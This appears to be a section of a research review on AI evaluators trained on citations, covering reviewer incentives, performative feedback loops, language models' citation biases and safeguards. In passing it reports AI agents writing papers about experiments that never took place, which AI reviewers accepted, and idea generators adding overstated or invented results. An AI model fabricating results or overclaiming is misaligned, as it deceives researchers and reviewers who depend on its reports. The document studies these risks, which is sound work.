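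A judge that can't check references may penalise honest ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model treated a citation of earlier work as evidence that an idea lacked originality. An author or a generator could then score better by hiding the earlier work. Letting the judge search the literature did not remove the problem, partly because finding no earlier work is weak evidence that none exists.

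### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

When checking is rare, polishing a paper can pay better than improving it. You and colleagues express this as a choice about how to divide one unit of effort. Reviewers verify a paper's claims with probability q and otherwise rely on appearances, and γ is the return on improving appearances. An author gains most by putting effort into sound work until its marginal return falls to:

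(1 − q) × γ

Suppose the marginal return on sound work starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 as the share of effort the author spends on it rises to 100 per cent. With γ at 0.8 and half of all papers verified, the author spends 60 per cent of their effort on sound work. If reviewers verify one paper in ten, that share drops to 28 per cent. If AI writing tools then raise γ to 1.2, the share drops to zero. The threshold at which sound work stops does not depend on how accurate the field's judgments have been so far, so You and colleagues warn that a prestigious venue can be close to collapse without any visible sign.

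Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, let the reviewers respond as well. In their game, authors choose between exploratory research and work designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick judgments based on appearances. If x is the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are quick, the advantage of each less demanding choice is:

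authors: α + β × y

reviewers: γ + κ × x

These constants are unrelated to those in the earlier formulas. When β and κ are positive, each group's shortcuts make the other's more attractive. Quick reviews favour work designed for acceptance, and a large volume of such work leaves reviewers less time to be careful.

With α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.5, authors do better by aiming for acceptance once more than 40 per cent of reviews are quick, and reviewers do better with quick reviews once more than 60 per cent of authors aim for acceptance. A community below both thresholds moves towards exploration and careful review, and one above both moves towards aiming for acceptance and quick review. If a community is above only one threshold, the outcome depends on its starting point and on which group adapts faster. The same rules can therefore support either a healthy community or an unhealthy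 one, and a temporary programme of audits could have a lasting effect if it moved a community far enough.

Liu and colleagues call this a warning mechanism, not a forecast, and their numerical examples use invented values. Nobody has measured how strongly each side responds to the other. The authors in the game also compete for acceptance, so the model applies more directly to journal tiers and review scores as training targets than to citations.

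There is better evidence that AI reviewers can be fooled. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *BadScientist*, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI review systems accepted up to 82 per cent of them, and some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave a passing score. In a separate audit of automated research systems, an auditor given only the manuscripts was 53.7 per cent accurate at judging whether there was a hidden methodological problem. Access to code and other working files raised this to 81.5 per cent. A citation judge that reads only titles and abstracts has even less information than an auditor given the manuscripts.

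### What citation-trained generators produce

Tong and colleagues, Kale and colleagues, and Li and Jacobson have each used citation predictions to train an idea generator or to choose among its ideas. All three teams used language models to evaluate the results, and the evaluations were generally favourable. None of the teams reports how wide a range of topics the ideas cover, how often their claims are overstated, or what happens when someone carries them out.

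A language model's preference for an idea is uncertain evidence of the idea's quality. *HindSight* (2026) scored AI-written ideas by whether they matched papers that appeared over the next 30 months, and found that ideas that language models rated as more novel tended to match less. It warns that training against such judges could produce "impressive-sounding but ultimately vacuous ideas". However, its measure favours conventional ideas, because an idea ahead of its time would not match any papers from those 30 months.

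There are examples of overclaiming, but no measurements of how often it happens. Kale and colleagues instructed their generator not to mention performance or use phrases such as "state-of-the-art". One of their published samples, a system for detecting faked faces, still claims "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". The untrained model's idea for the same goal made no such claim. But the version trained only to imitate published ideas also described an improvement in results, so the habit may have come from imitation rather than the citation reward. Tong and colleagues' samples likewise contain invented results both before and after training. Either team could settle the question by counting such claims in the ideas it has already generated.

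Kale and colleagues also observe that training made the ideas more concrete, with clearer components and more engineering detail. In the face-detection sample, the trained generator names its system and gives acronyms to five of its parts. The detail might help someone build the system, or it might only make the text resemble a successful paper. The models that judged the ideas were told to reward specificity, so their approval doesn't show whether the detail is useful.

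The evidence on topic range comes from models without citation training. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave language models the context that preceded real papers and compared the models' ideas with the papers' own. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range and mostly combined existing work. A citation reward would probably narrow the range further by favouring popular approaches, but this is an inference. Supplying a starting paper or a goal, as Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues do, would limit how far a generator could drift towards popular topics.

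Any narrowing of topics in the published literature so far is hard to blame on AI. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that topics stayed diverse everywhere except in computer science, where they had begun to converge before language models came into wide use.

Feasibility has received even less attention. *MindFlow* (2026), a system for generating ideas, scores feasibility by the citation influence of related papers, which measures popularity rather than whether anyone could do the work. Gu and colleagues, who train on individual researchers' taste, address feasibility more directly. They reduce the reward when a separate model rates the proposed study as difficult to carry out or evaluate. Citation-trained generators could use the same penalty, though it relies on a model's assessment. Tong and colleagues leave feasibility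 and diversity to future work.

They also suggest carrying out some of the ideas. In the earlier trial, an ordinary language model's ideas lost their advantage once people tried them, which is a reason for caution. Citation training could reduce that drop if the judge has learned which ideas prove useful, or increase it if the judge has learned which ones sound useful.

A direct test would be to generate two ideas from each of a set of starting papers, one with the model before training and one with the model after it, and run both experiments. If the trained model's idea truly produced the better result in 60 per cent of pairs, about 200 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Those 400 experiments would be very expensive in biology but are feasible in machine learning, where automated systems already turn written ideas into code and run it.

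## What happens when AI evaluators shape the literature?

Developers test a citation predictor on papers whose citations arrived before anyone had used its predictions. Once people act on the predictions, those predictions affect which papers get cited. Suppose a funder ranks new papers with an AI research evaluator and supports projects that build on the top papers. Researchers use the same ranking to decide what to read, and AI agents use it to choose their starting points. Researchers and agents cite the work they build on, so highly ranked papers gain citations partly because of their rank. A few years later, the developer trains the next evaluator on those citations.

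Part of this loop already exists in Li and Jacobson's idea generator, where MIRAI's predictions help determine which new papers the system builds on. But no study has followed an evaluator through deployment, new citations and retraining, so the evidence comes from separate parts of the loop.

### Stable predictions and good ones

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

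They set out two standards for judging such a model. A model M is stable if no other model N would predict better on the data that results from using M. It is optimal if no other model, judged on the data that results from its own use, would have a lower error:

stable: error of M on M's data ≤ error of N on M's data

optimal: error of M on M's data ≤ error of N on N's data

Retraining a stable model gives back the same model, so its developer sees no reason to change it.

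Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for citations. Suppose papers on topic A would win 60 per cent of comparisons with papers on topic B if nobody used an evaluator, and each percentage point by which the evaluator's prediction exceeds 50 adds 0.3 points to the actual share. Predicting 60 per cent then raises the actual share to 63. Retraining raises the prediction to 63, which raises the actual share to 63.9, and with further retraining the two converge at 64.3.

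| Evaluator | Predicted wins for A | Actual wins for A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before anyone acts on it | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal evaluator, meaning only the one with the lowest prediction error, exaggerates A's chances. Its error is lowest because it pushes more wins towards A, which makes the results easier to predict. Neither standard accounts for whether A deserves the extra attention.

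Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point under certain conditions, including that predictions don't affect outcomes too strongly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) calls stability a "vacuous guarantee" in some self-fulfilling cases, and describes one in which retraining leads to the model with the highest error.

### How two equal topics drift apart

A funder who moves money every year can have a much stronger effect than the one in the table. Suppose topics A and B are equally promising and the funder starts with 50 projects on each. The evaluator trains on 100 pairs of papers, one from each topic. By luck, the A paper won 53 of them, so the evaluator learns to pick A. Each year the funder moves ten projects from B to A, stopping when B has ten left. Projects mostly cite work on their own topic, so assume that an A paper's chance of winning a new pair equals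 A's share of the projects.

| Year | Projects on A | Projects on B | Evaluator's accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The evaluator's accuracy rises from 50 to 90 per cent although it has learned nothing about the merits of either topic. If B had gained the early lead by chance, B would now have 90 projects and the evaluator would be just as accurate. The mistake also reduces the number of discoveries if each extra project on a topic adds less than the one before. If n projects on a topic produce √n discoveries a year, an even split gives 14.1 a year and the final split gives 12.6.

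*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against equating this with Goodhart's law. In the example, nobody games the metric, and the predictions match the citation record better every year. A developer watching for a fall in accuracy would therefore miss the problem.

### Which papers language models cite

The loop occurs only if rankings influence citations. Human readers do respond to position, since papers that appeared first in arXiv's daily list by accident received more citations. AI systems also influence citations because they increasingly help researchers choose references.

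In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to suggest references from memory for 10,000 journal papers. Fewer than half of its 274,951 suggestions matched real publications. About 90 per cent of the matches were among the 10 per cent most cited in their field and year, and more than 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, over twice the share in the papers' real reference lists. The gap remained when the team compared the matches with an equal number of the most cited references from each original list, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because the model recalls famous works more accurately.

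Newer models have a similar preference. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citing sentences from 1,746 language-technology papers and had six models, including GPT-5.1, write replacements with references. The models chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the original authors had chosen. The gap was widest in sentences that supported a claim. In sentences that criticised or contrasted with earlier work, some models chose slightly less cited papers than the original authors had, but all the models chose older ones.

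The models were also less critical, with 11 to 17 per cent of their citations contrasting with or disputing the cited work, compared with 19 per cent of the authors' citations. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed this. Critical and favourable citations add equally to a citation count, so the shift would not directly alter a training label. But readers would find fewer warnings about weak papers, which could help those papers keep gaining citations.

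Models might favour famous papers only because they recognise them. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* tested this with 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique. It kept the titles and abstracts, invented the authors, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each saw random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten. The most cited tenth of the papers received 23 to 30 per cent of each model's citations, compared with the 15.6 per cent expected if the models had no preference among the papers.

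The models mostly favoured the same papers, and tended to favour core methods over applications. Rewording the abstracts hardly changed one model's preferences, and when the researchers moved an abstract to a different record, the preference moved with it. The models could still have absorbed the field's opinion of these papers in training and recognised them by their content.

Eight experts who saw some of the same sets showed no detectable shared preference. But one expert completed 41 of the 53 sets. Nobody measured which papers were better, so the models' agreement could reflect either good judgment that the experts lacked or a shared bias.

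Algaba et al. and Liu et al. tested how models write references, not how they evaluate research. The experiment with hidden authors comes closest to testing an evaluator because the models had to choose between abstracts, as Scientific Judge does. But they were choosing papers to cite in a short review or position piece, not scoring them for merit.

### What AI-written papers add to the record

A shared preference becomes more serious as AI systems write more papers. Suppose two equally good papers have 40 citations each, and 100 AI-written papers then each cite one of them. If the AI systems chose at random, each paper would end with about 90 citations. If they share a preference and 70 of the 100 cite the first paper, the totals are 110 and 70. The gap is 36 per cent of the larger total, so the pair meets Tong and colleagues' rules for training data. Because the preference depends on the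 abstract, the next evaluator can learn it.

The experiment with hidden authors also tested what happens when AI-written papers join the pool. In each round, each of eight models wrote 120 papers, which became candidates for citation in that model's next round. By the last round, the original papers made up less than a tenth of the pool. The models cited an original paper 63 per cent of the times they saw one, up from 33 per cent at the start, but the originals' share of all citations fell to 15.6 per cent. The models agreed much less about the AI-written papers than about the originals. A citation record full of AI-written papers would therefore reflect each model's individual habits as well as the preference the models share.

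Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist. An invented reference usually doesn't add to any real paper's citation count, because the database can't match it to a record, but a real paper loses a citation if an invented one takes its place. Real references that many AI systems choose for the same reasons are probably a larger problem for training labels, because they all count as citations and checks for invented references won't remove them.

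Developers could give less weight to citations from AI-written papers, but they would first have to identify those papers. Many papers also combine human and AI work, and a person may have checked every reference that a model suggested.

### Is research already narrowing?

The largest study of AI use in science found that papers using AI received more citations but covered a narrower range of topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. These received nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. Scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't, partly because they published three times as many papers.

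Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They took equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its furthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers. This compares two groups of papers, not science before and after AI, and the AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total.

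These findings are correlations, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI use caused the higher impact. Most of their data also predates language models, and none of it concerns AI evaluators. They identified data availability as the main factor behind the narrowing. A topic's existing popularity and citation impact were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used, so the narrowing doesn't seem to result from chasing citations.

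If papers that use AI get twice as many citations, an evaluator trained on citations could learn to give higher scores to proposals that use AI, and therefore to topics with plenty of data. Nobody has tested whether existing evaluators do this.

Computer science has narrowed more visibly. Lu, Bao and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026). They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers' main keywords were distributed. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. For keywords, it rose from 0.26 in 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer design behind current language models, to 0.33 in 2025. For citations, it rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. More than half of the researchers' moves between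 subfields were into AI.

Lu and colleagues' data is observational too, and the narrowing began years before modern AI evaluators existed. If the literature keeps narrowing after one is introduced, that won't prove the evaluator caused it. The study does suggest that even without AI evaluators, researchers crowd into successful areas, so a system that rewards popular topics would add to an existing trend.

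Lu and colleagues' simulation is closer to the problem of AI evaluators. It has 100 scientists, five of whom submit about ten times as many papers as the rest. When scientists who submit more also review more, accepted papers cluster around the tastes of those five. If many funders shared one AI evaluator, influence would be even more concentrated. The simulation is meant as an illustration, not a prediction, and it models human reviewers, not AI ones.

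The ideas AI agents propose may add to the narrowing. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found that agents mostly recombined existing methods, which makes them better suited to extending established work than to exploring widely. An evaluator that rewarded unfamiliar ideas might counteract this tendency.

### The case for an evaluator that ignores names

An AI evaluator could also weaken the Matthew effect, because it can read every new abstract in a field without relying on famous names to choose among them. Scientific Judge doesn't receive the names of authors or journals, and Rasool and colleagues' ReviewGuard gave high ratings to some heavily cited papers that conferences had rejected.

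AI evaluators could help readers find many more excellent papers than they would by following famous authors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new papers have famous authors, and one paper in ten is excellent, regardless of who wrote it. A reader who reads only the famous authors finds ten excellent papers. An evaluator that flags 60 per cent of excellent papers and 10 per cent of the rest, whoever the author, would flag 150 papers. Sixty of these would be excellent, including 54 by authors the reader would have ignored.

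Some evidence suggests that personal connections influence models' citations less than humans'. Liu and colleagues found that 7 to 10 per cent of human citations went to work by the authors themselves or their direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6 per cent of the models'. Human authors may have good reasons to cite a collaborator whose work they know well, but the difference should help researchers who lack connections. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), a study of gender bias in models' choice of references, describes earlier tests in which models' suggestions showed weaker biases by ethnicity, gender and country than human citations did.

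Hiding authors' names matters because even names that carry no information can affect an AI evaluator's preferences. In the experiment with invented authors, the made-up names and dates accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mostly because of the surnames, while the papers' content accounted for about 90 per cent.

The stronger objection to a text-only evaluator is that everyone who uses it will miss the same papers. In the example above, it misses 40 of the 100 excellent papers. If ten funders all rely on it, the same 40 go unnoticed. Ten independent readers who each recognised only 30 per cent of excellent papers would together miss about three, if they had time to read everything:

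100 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3

Using models from several companies restores only part of this independence. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* found that even the best possible mixture of its eleven models retained more than half of the average model's excess concentration. A text-only evaluator can therefore help unknown authors if their papers resemble what models favour, but it may do little for other unknown authors.

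### Weakening the loop

The most direct safeguard is to train only on citations from before the evaluator came into use. The cut-off must apply to the date of each citation, not the date of the paper, because a 2015 paper can gain citations from an evaluator's users in 2027. An evaluator trained this way becomes outdated, however. ReviewGuard's correlation with later citations was 0.71 for papers from 2023 but 0.67 for those from 2024 and 2025. The newest papers had little time to collect citations, which may explain some of the decline. Developers could keep an old evaluator and examine the topics on which a retrained one disagrees with it.

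They could also withhold the evaluator's rankings from randomly chosen topics. In the example of two equal topics, the evaluator would be 90 per cent accurate where the funder used its rankings and 50 per cent accurate in similar pairs where nobody did. The gap would show that the evaluator was creating the results it predicted. A real comparison would need many topics, since topics differ. Researchers or agents working on the withheld topics may also still see rankings from neighbouring fields.

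Funders can award some grants at random to support work that the evaluator would reject. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that judging whether a model is optimal requires the data that would have resulted from different decisions, and random choices supply some of it. The loss of excellent projects can be modest. If 40 per cent of the evaluator's choices and 10 per cent of random ones are excellent, a funder who awards 20 of 100 grants at random expects 34 excellent projects instead of 40.

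However, citations are a poor way to judge those randomly chosen projects, because a good project on B will still get few citations if nine-tenths of researchers work on A. The funder would need expert assessments or experimental results, or would have to assign whole topics at random so that each had enough researchers to cite its work. Equal visibility alone may not help when AI systems choose the references. In the experiment with hidden authors, the models still concentrated their citations even though every paper was equally likely to appear. Showing them neglected papers more often might help, but nobody has tested it.

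Using the evaluator only for advice, as Rasool and colleagues recommend for ReviewGuard, is the easiest safeguard to adopt but also the weakest. If advisory use cut the evaluator's influence in the first example from 0.3 to 0.1 points, A would settle at 61.1 per cent of wins instead of 64.3. But busy people may follow advice almost every time. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that agents produced results faster than people could review them, and an editor in that position may have little else to go on. An agent that takes its starting papers from the top of a ranking isn't treating the ranking as advice.

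Institutions can check whether their use of an AI evaluator is advisory in practice by recording how often people overrule it. They should also record which rankings people and agents saw, and when. Otherwise, developers can't tell which later citations the evaluator may have influenced.
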